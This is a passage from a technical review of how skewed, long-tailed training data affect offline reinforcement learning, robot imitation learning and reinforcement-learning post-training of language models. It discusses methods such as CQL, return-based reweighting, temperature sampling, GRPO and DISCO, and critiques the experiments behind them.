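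Most methods therefore keep the agent close to what the data contain. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this conservatism the field's dominant design principle. A widely used example is conservative Q-learning (CQL), which trains its value function Q(x, a) by minimising

½ (TD error)² + c × [average Q of actions the network rates highly − average Q of actions in the data]

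The part in brackets lowers the values of attractive actions that the data don't support and raises the values of recorded ones. The constant c sets the amount of caution and is the same in every state.

### One level of caution, two rooms

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argued in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* that a single c cannot suit a skewed log. They considered data in which visits to states follow a power law and the rarely visited states contain the best behaviour. This combination arises when a goal is hard to reach, because only good runs get near it.

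Their example is a grid of four connected rooms, where the agent starts in the first and earns a reward only when it reaches a square in the last. The controller that produced the data chose the right move with a probability that rose from 10% to 100%. The log therefore contains a lot of aimless wandering in the first room and a few near-perfect moves in the last.

CQL could not complete the route with either c = 5 or c = 20. With c = 5, it got out of the first room by combining useful moves from different runs, but failed in the last room because it departed from the few good examples and took actions whose values it had estimated wrongly. With c = 20, it copied the good moves in the last room, but also copied the wandering in the first room.

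Jiang and colleagues support the example with a theorem adapted from earlier work. Let d(x) be the share of the data in state x, and D(x) the distance between the learned policy and the recorded behaviour there. For a common state x₁ and a rare state x₂, the theorem depends on the average of

(√(D(x₁)/d(x₁)) − √(D(x₂)/d(x₂)))²

When this number is large, the agent must be more cautious to stay safe, which leaves less room to improve on the data. Suppose the common state has 1% of the data and the rare one 0.01%. If the policy departs from the data by 0.1 in both, the expression is about 810. If it departs by 0.1 in the common state and 0.001 in the rare one, the expression is zero. The ideal agent would depart from the data in each state in proportion to how much data there is for that state.

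This advice works only if the logged behaviour in rare states is good. In a driving log, some rare states are skids and near-collisions that follow a driver's mistake. An agent that stays close to the data there would copy whatever the driver did next.

### Eight hundred useful transitions, then 21

Jiang and colleagues also tested CQL on AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a goal and gets no reward until it arrives. In their logs, the robot always starts in the same area but heads for varying goals, few of which match the one used in testing. They made four datasets for a medium-sized maze:

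| Dataset | Transitions near the start | Transitions near the test goal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 104,000 | 800 | 130 |
| Medium | 83,000 | 300 | 280 |
| Hard | 84,000 | 90 | 930 |
| Hard+ | 90,000 | 21 | 4,300 |

The paper gives the total size as a million transitions in one place and 100,000 in another. The larger figure must be right, since the Easy set has 104,000 transitions from the starting area alone.

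CQL's normalised score fell from about 60 on Easy to about 20 on Hard, and the method failed on Hard+. The score of TD3+BC, another cautious method, fell from 20 to zero. An ordinary average shows the failure here, unlike in Zipf's Playroom, because every test run has to end in the rare area.

But the experiment does not separate skew from scarcity. The Hard+ dataset is more skewed than the Easy one, but it also has 38 times fewer transitions near the goal, only 21, perhaps from just a few visits. Keeping those 21 and discarding most of the transitions near the start would remove much of the skew. If CQL still failed, the problem would be a shortage of examples.

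Adding prioritised replay, which seems a natural remedy, lowered CQL's score on every dataset except Hard+. Jiang and colleagues tracked 500 state-action pairs near the start and 500 near the goal, and TD errors were larger near the goal, so the agent would replay those transitions more often. They suggest that replaying some transitions more often changes which actions appear typical of the data, and how heavily CQL penalises an action depends on how typical it appears. An online agent can correct the resulting mistakes with new experience.

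Their own remedy is retrieval. For each state, the agent looks up the ten most similar states in a second dataset and receives their average as an extra input. Its score held steady from Easy to Medium, and its lead over CQL widened through Hard. On Hard+ it failed, as the other methods did. The comparison is biased towards retrieval because CQL had no access to the second dataset.

Retrieval also doesn't fix the original problem, because the agent still uses one c for all states. When Jiang and colleagues tried four values of c on AntMaze, they chose the lowest, 5, at every level of imbalance. They never tested caution that varies with the amount of data, although their four-room example shows the need for it.

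*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) drops the penalty on unfamiliar actions. Its agent considers many models of the world that fit the data and maximises its expected return across them. In a simple choice problem, this worked well on low-quality data where conservative methods failed, and on standard benchmarks it was competitive with the leading conservative methods.

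### Reweighting by return

*Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Hong, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) uses "imbalanced" in a different sense, for datasets in which a few recorded runs earn high returns and most earn low ones. An agent trained to stay close to such data mostly imitates bad behaviour. The paper's remedy is to keep the agent close only to the good runs, which the algorithm has to identify itself.

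It learns a weight w(x, a) for every transition, which makes the dataset resemble one that a better policy would have produced. A neural network computes the weights, and training maximises the average over the data of

w(x, a) r − λ₁ (w(x′) − w(x, a))²

minus λ₂ times a measure of how far the reweighted data have moved from the original. Here r is the reward, x′ is the next state, w(x′) is that state's overall weight, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. The reward term favours transitions that pay. Without the squared term, the weights could pile up on the few rewarded transitions and ignore the steps that lead to them, so this term asks for as much weight leaving a state as entering it. The last penalty stops the weights from concentrating on a handful of transitions.

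Each training round draws a batch from the log, updates the transition weights, and then uses the weighted transitions to update the policy and value function. The method therefore works with any standard offline algorithm.

Hong and colleagues made 72 datasets by mixing random behaviour with 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of runs from a competent policy, in four simulated walking tasks. The runs start from similar states in 32 datasets and from diverse states in another 32, and the remaining eight are small versions with 50,000 transitions. The learned weights beat uniform sampling in all three groups. A simpler method, which samples runs according to their total return, did about as well as the learned weights when the starting states were similar but worse when they varied. A poor policy can earn a high return if it starts near the goal, so sampling by return can favour its runs.

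The summary scores discard the top and bottom quarter of results, so they may reflect little of the performance on datasets where only 1% of runs are good. The paper's measure of imbalance averages the squared amount by which each run's return exceeds the mean, counting runs below the mean as zero. It does not measure how rare good runs are. If good runs earn 100 and bad ones earn nothing, a dataset with 1% good runs scores 98, and one with 50% scores 1,250.

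This kind of reweighting could harm an agent that faces rare situations. Suppose a household robot's log shows many successful attempts to fetch cups and a few failed attempts to fetch a teapot. Weighting by reward favours the cup attempts, so the teapot attempts make up an even smaller share of the weighted data. The squared term does not prevent this, because Hong and colleagues chose a version that ignores how often each starting situation occurs, in order to handle logs whose recordings begin anywhere. Only the last penalty, which keeps the weights near the original data, would protect the teapot attempts.

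### Rare moments in driving logs

Guillen-Perez (2025), in *Mining the Long Tail*, tested resampling for rare situations on more than 100,000 recorded scenes from Waymo's driving data. Most of the recorded time is uneventful. Guillen-Perez trained CQL agents that differed in which moments they practised most, and tested them in a simulator on held-out scenes:

| What the agent practised more | Collisions | Left the road |
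|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain CQL) | 16.0% | 29.5% |
| Nothing (CQL with an imitation loss) | 14.0% | 24.0% |
| Moments that hand-written rules rate as dangerous | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| Moments when the driver did something unusual | 6.5% | 16.5% |
| Moments when five simpler models disagreed | 5.5% | 15.0% |

The paper mainly compares its resampled agents with plain CQL, which had a collision rate of 16.0%. But the resampled agents apparently also used the imitation loss, so 14.0% is the fairer baseline. Every reported rate is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests either rounding or a test of 200 scenes instead of the 1,000 the paper describes. With 200 scenes, collisions would have fallen from 28 to 11.

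None of these rules needs situations to be labeled by type. For instance, the method finds unusual actions by counting how often each combination of acceleration and turning occurs in the log. An agent in a Zipfian environment could do the same without being told what is rare.

Resampling helped CQL here, although it hurt CQL in AntMaze. One likely reason is that Guillen-Perez calculated the priorities once, before training, whereas prioritised replay keeps changing them. Another is that the recorded drivers were mostly competent, so training more on unusual moments rarely meant imitating bad driving. As in AntMaze, rare moments affect the ordinary average, since one collision ruins the result for a whole scene. The published results don't include separate scores for rare scenes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from them.

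### Copying demonstrations

Many robots learn without rewards. In behaviour cloning, a person demonstrates a task and a network learns to predict the demonstrated action from what the robot sees. The robot doesn't explore, so there is no long wait for a first reward on a rare task. But the rare task still contributes little to each update, and training on common tasks still interferes with it. Small mistakes can also move the robot into positions that no demonstration covers, where it makes bigger mistakes.

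Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, calculated how large the error on each behaviour can be when the shares are unequal. Training weights each behaviour by its frequency, so if the average error is L, the error on a behaviour with a share ρ_i of the recorded steps can be as high as L/ρ_i. In the worst case, a behaviour with half of the data has twice the average error, and one with 3% has about 33 times the average.

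They also solved a case in which the policy has a single parameter θ and each behaviour has its own ideal value. The learned θ is the average of the ideal values, weighted by ρ_i. If the ideal value is −1 for 90% of the data and +1 for the other 10%, the learned θ is −0.8, and the policy moves the wrong way in every rare situation. A neural network can respond differently in different states, so it does not have to average the behaviours, but the example shows how sharing parameters can prevent a policy from learning a rare behaviour.

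### Ten tasks, from 46 demonstrations to five

*Beyond the Majority*, published in February 2026, tested this on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm. Its skewed training set, LIBERO-Core-LT, contains 46 demonstrations of the most common task and 28, 19, 15, 11, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 of the others. This is close to a Zipfian distribution with α = 0.9, a milder skew than in any of Chan and colleagues' environments. The three common tasks all involve putting a black bowl on a plate. The rare ones include putting a wine bottle on a rack.

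The researchers fine-tuned MiniVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Averaged over the ten tasks, it succeeded in about 52% of attempts when trained on 38 to 47 demonstrations of every task, and in 26.5% when trained on the skewed set. The average fell from 74% to 54% on the three common tasks and from 43% to 15% on the other seven. The rare tasks were harder even with balanced data, so their low scores reflect difficulty as well as rarity, as in Zipf's Labyrinth.

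Resampling did not help. The researchers drew each task j, which has n_j demonstrations, with probability

n_j^q / (n_1^q + n_2^q + … + n_10^q)

where q = 1 keeps the original frequencies and q = 0 makes all tasks equally likely. Average success was 25.1% at q = 0.75, 25.1% at q = 0.5 and 27.1% at q = 0.25. With about 900 test attempts behind each average, luck alone could produce differences of this size. At q = 0.25, the rarest task's share of training rises from 3.2% to 7.9%, but the model still sees only the same five demonstrations. *Beyond the Majority* blames this lack of variety.

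However, the only published result is a uniform average across tasks. Resampling may have improved the rare tasks and worsened the common ones by the same amount, which would not be visible in that average.

### When resampling works

Patil, Belt and colleagues (2025), in *Using Temperature Sampling to Effectively Train Robot Learning Policies on Imbalanced Datasets*, got a better result from the same formula by changing q during training. They used 40 simulated tasks from the same family, some with 50 demonstrations each and the rest with 15 or 20. Holding q at 0.2 barely raised average success, from 0.76 to 0.77, while gradually lowering q from 1 to 0.2 raised average success to 0.85. They suspect that the model first learns general skills from the common tasks and can then specialise without overfitting to the rare ones.

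They chose this schedule after trying many, so the reported results may overstate its benefit. It can also lower success on common tasks. In a second simulator, seven kinds of pick-and-place task had 3,000 demonstrations each and the other tasks had 50. Training on rare tasks mostly at the end gave success rates of 0.31 on rare tasks and 0.12 on common ones. The reverse order gave 0.24 on rare tasks and 0.17 on common ones.

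Parekh and colleagues also report that giving each behaviour equal weight improved success in experiments with nine or ten demonstrations of the rare behaviour. They warn that the robot still does not learn every behaviour equally well. If dropping a ball into a large bin and throwing it at a moving target get equal weight in training, the robot will master dropping first, and may overfit to that task while still learning to throw.

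These results suggest that resampling works better when the rare examples are varied. Guillen-Perez had a very large log with many different unusual moments, while the rarest task in LIBERO-Core-LT had five demonstrations. Differences between the models and tasks could also explain the pattern, and no experiment has varied the number of rare examples while holding everything else fixed.

### Skew or missing data?

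The balanced set in *Beyond the Majority* has 435 demonstrations and the skewed one has 154, so the comparison changes both the amount of data and its balance. Some of the fall from 52% to 26.5% would probably have happened even if the researchers had removed demonstrations evenly.

The most common task has 46 demonstrations in both sets, which is 11% of the larger set and 30% of the smaller one, yet its success rate fell from 78.9% to 56.7% with the smaller set. Rarity can't explain the drop. The model may have lost useful practice from the other tasks, or it may have trained for less time. Both training runs used the same settings, apparently including the number of passes through the data. If so, the smaller set, with a third of the demonstrations, got about a third of the updates.

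*Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*, from October 2026, repeated the comparison with the same model and the same numbers of demonstrations, and got quite different results:

| Task | Demonstrations, balanced → skewed | Success, February paper | Success, October paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl beside the plate, onto the plate | 46 → 46 | 78.9% → 56.7% | 56.6% → 68.4% |
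| Ketchup into the basket | 42 → 15 | 67.8% → 56.7% | 50.3% → 55.2% |
| Bowl onto the cabinet | 47 → 8 | 52.2% → 0% | 54.6% → 36.7% |
| Wine bottle onto the rack | 38 → 5 | 11.1% → 0% | 26.2% → 0% |
| Average of all ten | 435 → 154 | 52% → 26.5% | 57.2% → 40.8% |

In the October results, the model did better on the most common task after skewed training, as expected if a larger share of the data helps. It also placed the bowl on the cabinet in over a third of attempts, up from zero in the earlier paper. The October paper does not explain these differences. Its published training logs confirm the gap in training time, with 100,738 updates on the balanced set and 34,622 on the skewed one.

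Two baselines that should match differ by 14 points, which is more than most of the improvements that either paper reports. This makes comparisons across papers unreliable, and the results within each paper may also be unstable.

Comparing a balanced set of 154 demonstrations, about 15 per task, with the skewed set would show the effect of skew, and comparing it with the full set would show the effect of having less data.

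Parekh and colleagues ran this kind of test on a smaller scale, with a simulated arm that picks up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. The balanced set had 21 demonstrations for each position. The skewed sets had the same total of 63, with nine for one position and 27 for each of the others. They also tested two tasks, opening a drawer and moving a slider, with either 15 demonstrations of each or 20 of one and 10 of the other. Over ten training runs per dataset, success on the rarer behaviour was significantly lower than with balanced data in all five comparisons.

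So rare behaviours suffer even when the dataset does not shrink. But the number of demonstrations of the rare position still fell from 21 to nine, so the experiment doesn't show whether the other 54 demonstrations did any harm. Training on nine demonstrations of each position as well would test this. If the robot did just as badly on the rare position, the cause would be too few examples, and resampling could do little. If it did better, the extra demonstrations of the common positions would be doing harm.

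### Where the attempts fail

*Beyond the Majority* divides each attempt into approaching the object and everything after that. On the seven rarer tasks, the robot was four times as likely to fail during the approach after skewed training as after balanced training. Among attempts that reached the object, it was only 1.6 times as likely to fail later. The researchers therefore blame poor spatial reasoning, meaning that the robot misjudges where things are relative to its hand.

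These ratios depend heavily on the starting point. With balanced data, the robot seldom failed during the approach but failed about half the time afterwards, and a risk of one half cannot quadruple. Averaging the same published results as success rates gives a different impression:

| Seven rarer tasks | Balanced data | Skewed data |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the object | 87% | 56% |
| Finished the task after reaching the object | 49% | 19% |

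Success fell by about 30 percentage points in both phases, and the proportional drop was larger in the second. The approach is a weak point, but the figures do not show that it is the main one.

The proposed remedy improves only how the arm approaches an object. It takes the part of a common demonstration in which the arm moves towards the bowl, replaces the bowl with a rare object such as the wine bottle, and renders the scene again. For real-robot videos, software finds the original object and paints the new one over it. The researchers label the new clips with the instruction "approach the wine bottle" and reword the original instructions so that each also begins with an approach.

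With six such clips per task, average success rose from 26.5% to 36.1%. On a real arm with six tasks and four to 20 demonstrations of each, it rose from 39.1% to 54.1%. Common tasks also improved. In a control experiment, the clips alone gave 26.9% and the rewording alone 26.0%, so neither helped on its own. Three clips per task gave 28.8% and nine gave 32.0%. The researchers suggest that too many clips of approaching leave the model with too little training on finishing. Some of the gain at six may also be luck, since they picked the best of several settings.

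When the October team tried this method, it raised their higher baseline only from 40.8% to 44.8%. Success at putting the wine bottle on the cabinet fell from 38.1% to 20.9%.

### Falling back on common actions

The October paper instead attributes the problem to weak visual grounding. It argues that a robot that cannot tell from the image what a rare task requires does what it has practised most. To test this, the researchers placed one object on each side of a container and trained the robot to fetch one or the other as instructed. They kept the number of demonstrations for one object fixed and reduced the number for the other until the ratio reached 20 to 1.

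They then asked for the rare object and looked at the probabilities that the model gave to moving left or right. If P_common and P_rare are the probabilities of moving towards the common and the rare object, the bias is

P_common / (P_common + P_rare)

A robot with no preference would score 0.5. The bias grew with the ratio, as did the share of attempts in which the arm started towards the wrong object. Hiding the relevant parts of the image strengthened the bias. Swapping which object was common reversed it, so the arm did not simply prefer one side.

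This is some of the most direct evidence that common experience influences behaviour in rare situations, because it shows what the robot does instead of the right action. But here too, the rare object becomes rarer relative to the others and the robot also gets less practice with it. The researchers acknowledge that they measured the combined effect of these two changes.

Their training method makes the model depend more on the image. It finds the tenth of the image that matters most to both the instruction and the action, hides it, and has the model predict the action again. It then subtracts 0.3 times this second prediction from the normal one and trains the model so that the difference matches the demonstrated action. This lowers the scores of actions the model would predict even without that part of the image. The extra training has full weight for the rarest task and none for the most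 common.

Average success rose from 40.8% to 53.0%, close to the 57.2% achieved with the balanced set. The gain was not specific to rare tasks, since it was about 14 points on the three common tasks and 11 on the other seven. Success on the rarest task rose only from zero to 2.4%. Results for a second model are labeled "synthetic" without explanation, so they add no reliable support. On two real robot arms, the method beat the painted-object method in all four comparisons, for example by 25.7% to 17.3%, but the researchers did not test an ordinary baseline on the arms.

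They also tested hidden stratification, which is skew within a single task. The instruction was always to put a green block into a box, but the surrounding objects varied, with 50 demonstrations of one arrangement and as few as five of another. Success was generally lower on the rarer arrangements, though differences in complexity may partly explain this.

### Practice after demonstrations

Reinforcement learning could supply the variety that five demonstrations lack, because a robot that practises can approach the wine bottle in new ways. But it would not necessarily help rare tasks the most. In *TARS*, Park, Kim and Ro (2026) trained vision-language models to recognise images from classes with unequal numbers of examples. The models learned first from labelled examples and then by reinforcement learning, with the same kind of comparison between attempts that Qu and colleagues describe.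 The gains from reinforcement learning did not consistently reach the rare classes.

Park and colleagues therefore enlarge the updates for each class according to its rarity multiplied by the model's error rate on that class after the first stage. A rare class that the model already recognises gets little extra weight. The same idea could apply to robots, with tasks in place of classes. But comparing attempts still produces no update when every attempt at a task fails. This could easily happen with the wine bottle and rack task, which had no successes after skewed training in either paper.

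## Language models trained on unequal mixes of examples and tasks

Skew may also be useful, although most of the experiments so far treat it as an obstacle. Language models learn from text, which is roughly Zipfian, and they can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt without changing their weights. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked whether this ability comes from the statistics of the training data. The team included all four creators of the Zipfian environments.

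### Copying a label or remembering it

They trained small transformers on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence shows eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image for the model to label. A character keeps the same label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, three of the eight images show the same character as the ninth, and three others show a second character as a distraction. The model can answer by finding a matching image and copying its label (in-context learning), or by remembering the label from earlier sequences (in-weights learning).

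Two tests distinguish in-context learning from in-weights learning. The in-context test uses two characters that never appeared in training and assigns them the labels 0 and 1 at random in each sequence, so the model can't rely on remembered labels, and guessing is right half the time. The in-weights test uses familiar characters with their usual labels, but the ninth character, which the model must label, doesn't appear among the first eight, so there is no label to copy.

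When all characters were equally common, the models learned either in-context learning or memory for labels at the expense of the other. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and weakened memory for labels. Making more sequences bursty had the same effects.

The team then varied α, using 12,800 characters and making 90% of the sequences bursty. At α = 0, the model learned well from context but recalled no labels from training. As α rose, it lost in-context learning and got better at recalling labels for the ten most common characters. At α = 1, it did both well. At α = 3, its recall of even those ten labels got worse, because three characters made up 97% of the data. Its recall of labels for all other characters stayed at chance at every α.

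That last result is less absolute than it sounds, because "all the other characters" number 12,790. If the test draws them evenly, a model that had memorised the characters ranked 11 to 100 would score only 0.7%.

### Why a long tail favours a rule

The copying rule works for any character, while a remembered label helps only with its own. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a symmetry, because the rule still holds if one renames every token. For a simplified class of transformers, the paper also derives how data statistics govern the competition between remembering labels and learning the rule.

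The possible benefit of each method follows from simple arithmetic. At α = 0, remembering one label helps in one sequence out of 12,800, while copying solves nearly all the bursty sequences. At α = 3, remembering three labels is almost enough, so copying adds little. At α = 1, remembering the ten most common characters is useful because they account for 29% of the data. Copying still helps with the other 71%, which is spread over thousands of characters.

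In-context learning was already strong without skew (α = 0), so the main thing skew added at α = 1 was memory for common characters. Having many rare items encourages the copying rule, and an even distribution over many items provides them too. Chan and colleagues warn that the best α may depend on the training set-up.

The copying rule also does not help with a rare item whose answer is not in the context, such as a rare name in Zipf's Playroom. Architecture matters too, since recurrent networks, including LSTMs, which most of the Zipfian baselines use, never rose above chance on the in-context test.

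### Repetition can bring the rule sooner

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, measured how long such a rule takes to appear. Their model reads a list of token pairs, then one token from a pair, and must give that token's partner. Accuracy stays low for a long time and then rises suddenly. Repeating the relevant pair within a sequence made the rise happen up to four times sooner. Asking about two of the tokens unusually often throughout training made it happen up to twice as soon. The test data contained no repetition, so what the models learned carried over to evenly distributed questions.

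They explain the effect with a simpler task, in which the model must learn which of T positions matters and how to transform the d numbers found there. Neither part gets much of a training signal until the other has improved. If one particular input fills the relevant position in a fraction p of sequences, the length of the initial plateau is roughly proportional to

T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64 and p = 0.5, the plateau is about a quarter as long as without repetition. The model quickly learns how to transform the repeated input. This teaches it where to look, and it then learns the other inputs faster.

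This advantage is temporary. In the simple task, repetition slows learning in the long run. In the pairs task, too much repetition led models to adopt shortcuts that failed on the test, such as picking the most frequent partner in the list. One or two items in the data were common and the rest were equally rare, so the experiments do not show how the speed-up changes with α.

### The same order under two mixtures

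A model may learn things in a similar order whether or not its training data is skewed. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the same small transformer on two sets of 51.2 million arithmetic problems with lengths from 1 to 10. One set had equal numbers of each length, and the other had frequencies proportional to 1/length², which made the longest problems 100 times rarer than the shortest. Both models learned short problems first. Across the 5,955 test problems that both models learned during the recorded part of training, the correlation between the two models' learning orders was 0.87.

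But the skewed set made the hard problems rare, so frequency and difficulty had effects in the same direction. Making the longest problems the most common would show whether frequency can outweigh difficulty. The comparison also kept only those of the 10,000 test problems that both models learned within the recorded period. It therefore leaves out any problem that became too rare to learn, where skew would do the most harm.

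On real text, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned rarer tokens later, and it learned individual tokens fairly abruptly, much as the quantisation model assumes. It also learned tokens later when they depended on longer context, so here too rarity is not the only possible cause.

### Scoring each answer against its group

After learning from text, many language models train further by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The usual method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which makes the kind of comparison between attempts that Qu and colleagues describe. For each prompt, the model writes a group of G answers, and each answer i gets a reward r_i, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its advantage is

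A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one answer out of eight is right, it gets an advantage of about 2.6, and each wrong answer gets about −0.4.

The formula compares answers to the same prompt but doesn't adjust for how common that kind of prompt is, so a domain that supplies 75% of the prompts still supplies roughly 75% of the updates.

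A group of G answers gives no update if all are right or all are wrong. If each answer has a chance s of being right, the probability of this is s^G + (1 − s)^G. For groups of eight, that is 0.8% at s = 0.5 and 66% at s = 0.05. The effects of rarity and difficulty therefore multiply, as they do in an agent's wait for its first reward. A domain with 75% of the prompts and a 50% success rate produces about 27 times as many groups that give an update as one with 8.3% of the prompts and a 5% success rate, although it has only nine times as many prompts.

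Discarding uninformative prompts and drawing others can make the imbalance worse, because the batch fills with whatever kind of prompt most often gives mixed results. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) reports that filtering without balancing the classes made a text classifier over-predict the majority class and collapse on one dataset. Balancing without filtering still gave an unbalanced training signal. Doing both reached peak performance three to five times faster than balancing alone.

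A related imbalance can occur among the answers to a single prompt. In *ReCo*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) find that answers the model already favours dominate the update simply because they occur more often in the group. This may help explain Nguyen and colleagues' finding that training can reduce the number of problems a model solves when given many attempts.

### Three-quarters of the prompts from one domain

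Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, varied domain frequency directly. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 4,000 prompts from four domains: mathematics, film-review classification, factual questions and science questions. In the balanced run, each domain had 25% of the prompts. In four other runs, one domain had 75% and the others about 8.3% each. The left-hand results below average the three runs in which another domain dominated:

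| Test | 8.3% of prompts | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 88.7% | 89.6% | 90.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.1% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 23.1% | 23.8% | 24.4% |
| Factual questions (NQ) | 14.0% | 14.9% | 16.6% |
| Science questions (ARC) | 46.2% | 47.4% | 48.3% |

This experiment includes a control trained on an even mix, which the Zipfian environments lack, and uses the same model and total number of prompts for both mixes. Reducing a domain's share of the prompts from 25% to 8.3% lowered the score in all 15 comparisons, by 1.1 percentage points on average. Each difference is small enough that it could be noise, but the pattern is consistent. As with the robot demonstrations, a rarer domain also has fewer examples, about 330 prompts instead of 1,000, so the drop may come from having fewer examples rather than from the dominance of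 the other domains.

The effect can be much larger. A newer 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 43.4% on MATH when it trained mostly on mathematics, but 22.3% when factual questions dominated its training.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, DISCO, multiplies rewards by two weights. The domain weight is log(1 + 1/p_d), where p_d is the domain's share of the prompts. The difficulty weight is 1 divided by the share of correct answers in the group. DISCO also stops dividing by the standard deviation, because that division would cancel both weights. For domains with 75% and 8.3% of the prompts, the domain weights differ by a factor of three, which only partly offsets the ninefold difference in frequency. Weights of 1/p_d would offset it fully, but they gave lower average scores on all three models tested.

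The domain weight had little effect by itself. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it changed the average score by −0.3, 0.0 and +0.7 points on three models, while the two weights together changed it by +1.6, −0.1 and +1.7. Part of the 1.6-point gain on the first model may come from dropping the standard deviation. An existing GRPO variant that drops both the standard deviation and a correction for answer length gained 1.0 point on that model without either weight.

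### Equal shares and unequal gradients

As in Zipf's Labyrinth, training equally often on each task does not guarantee that each has equal influence. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, sampled tasks with equal probability and measured the gradient from each. In a mixture of three mathematics datasets, the squared gradient for basic arithmetic was up to 33 times as large as for the others. In a broader mixture, code produced squared gradients up to 15 times as large as competition mathematics, but code was among the tasks that improved least. Reward scale is an unlikely cause because GRPO already puts rewards on a common scale. The researchers also could not explain the differences by success rate, advantage or text length.

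They also let gradient size decide how often the model practised each task, with a minimum share of 10%. If large gradients meant that a task had more to teach, this should have raised the average. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the results on the mathematics mixture were:

| Test | Equal sampling | Sampling by gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| Basic arithmetic | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| MATH | 68.4% | 64.2% |
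| DeepScaleR (harder problems) | 41.4% | 34.2% |

With the new sampling, the model trained more on a task it had almost mastered and got worse at the others. But a smaller model from the same family did slightly better on average with the new sampling.

### Training for the worst task

One can also train for the task with the lowest score, instead of correcting for frequency or gradient size. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) starts from an objective that maximises the lowest expected reward across tasks. Pursuing this objective strictly worked badly because nearly all the weight stayed on the worst task until another fell behind, which left a number puzzle called Countdown with almost no training.

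Their algorithm therefore gives each task k a score

I_k + λJ_k

where J_k is its current reward and I_k its recent improvement, and moves practice towards tasks with low scores. A large λ favours the worst task, and a small one favours those that are improving slowly. The algorithm also corrects for uninformative prompts. If 80% of a task's prompts give all-right or all-wrong groups, it draws up to five times as many, so that the task keeps its intended share of the useful ones.

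In a test with nine puzzle tasks, this raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 percentage points over ordinary GRPO, and by 6 over a version that filters out uninformative prompts. Average accuracy fell as λ rose. With a larger model and a mixture of mathematics, science questions and visual-pattern puzzles written as text, accuracy on the worst task reached about 38%, compared with 25% for the filtering version. Training on one family of puzzles at a time did worse and tended to make the model forget earlier families, which suggests that interference affects language models too.

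The ordinary GRPO runs sampled every task equally, so these results concern difficulty, not rarity. A worst-task objective protects a rare task only if the model does badly on it. It can also waste training on a task that the model cannot learn, because the task's low reward and lack of improvement would lead the rule to keep giving it more practice. The algorithm also needs task labels.

### Scores for common and rare classes

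The *TARS* experiments come closest to a Zipfian test of GRPO. Park and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to name species and reported its accuracy separately for common and rare classes. For squirrels and damselflies, a common class has more than 100 training images and a rare one fewer than 20. For birds, the cutoffs are 20 and five.

| Classes | Before training | After supervised training | Then GRPO | Then GRPO, classes sampled equally |
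|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrels, common | 30.0% | 86.7% | 88.9% | 86.7% |
| Squirrels, rare | 7.1% | 42.9% | 42.1% | 52.4% |
| Damselflies, common | 24.4% | 77.8% | 80.7% | 77.8% |
| Damselflies, rare | 8.7% | 43.5% | 43.0% | 47.8% |
| Birds, common | 4.9% | 92.7% | 91.6% | 89.7% |
| Birds, rare | 3.7% | 65.8% | 67.9% | 71.3% |

For squirrels and damselflies, GRPO improved accuracy on the common classes and slightly lowered it on the rare ones. A shortage of prompts that produced both right and wrong answers does not fully explain the drop, since 59% of the prompts about rare squirrels produced both at the start. Compared with ordinary GRPO, sampling the classes equally raised accuracy on the rare classes in all three datasets, by up to ten points, and lowered it on the common ones by about two or three.

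Resampling did little for the robot with five demonstrations, but here the model generates its own answers, so repeating an image can still give it something new to learn from. These results may not carry over to long chains of reasoning or action, because naming a species takes a single short answer.

This study and the one on domains each compared two or three frequency levels. Neither varied α or plotted success over a wide range of frequencies, so they show that frequency matters but not where learning starts to fail.

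### What counts as rare after pretraining

An agent in a Zipfian environment starts with no experience, so the environment's frequencies describe nearly everything it will ever see. A language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, so examples that are rare in its reinforcement-learning data may not be rare in its training overall. In three runs of the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, film reviews made up 8.3% of the prompts, or about 330, yet the model classified almost 89% of test reviews correctly. So few prompts cannot have taught it English, and its earlier training text surely included many opinions about films.

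Pretraining can also introduce a skew. Before any training on species names, the vision-language model did about four times as well on common squirrels as on rare ones, and nearly three times as well on common damselflies. Those datasets come from wildlife observations, and species that people photograph often probably also appear often online. The gap was much smaller for birds, whose class sizes researchers skewed on purpose, but the bird scores were all so low that this comparison is only suggestive. Rare species may also be harder to tell apart.

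Pretraining also affects whether reinforcement learning can start, because it sets the chance that a first attempt succeeds. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) cites an empirical finding that reinforcement learning improves reasoning only when the training problems are not much harder than those in pretraining. That finding is about difficulty, but reinforcement learning could also fail to improve a model on a task that was rare in pretraining if the model almost never solves it at first.

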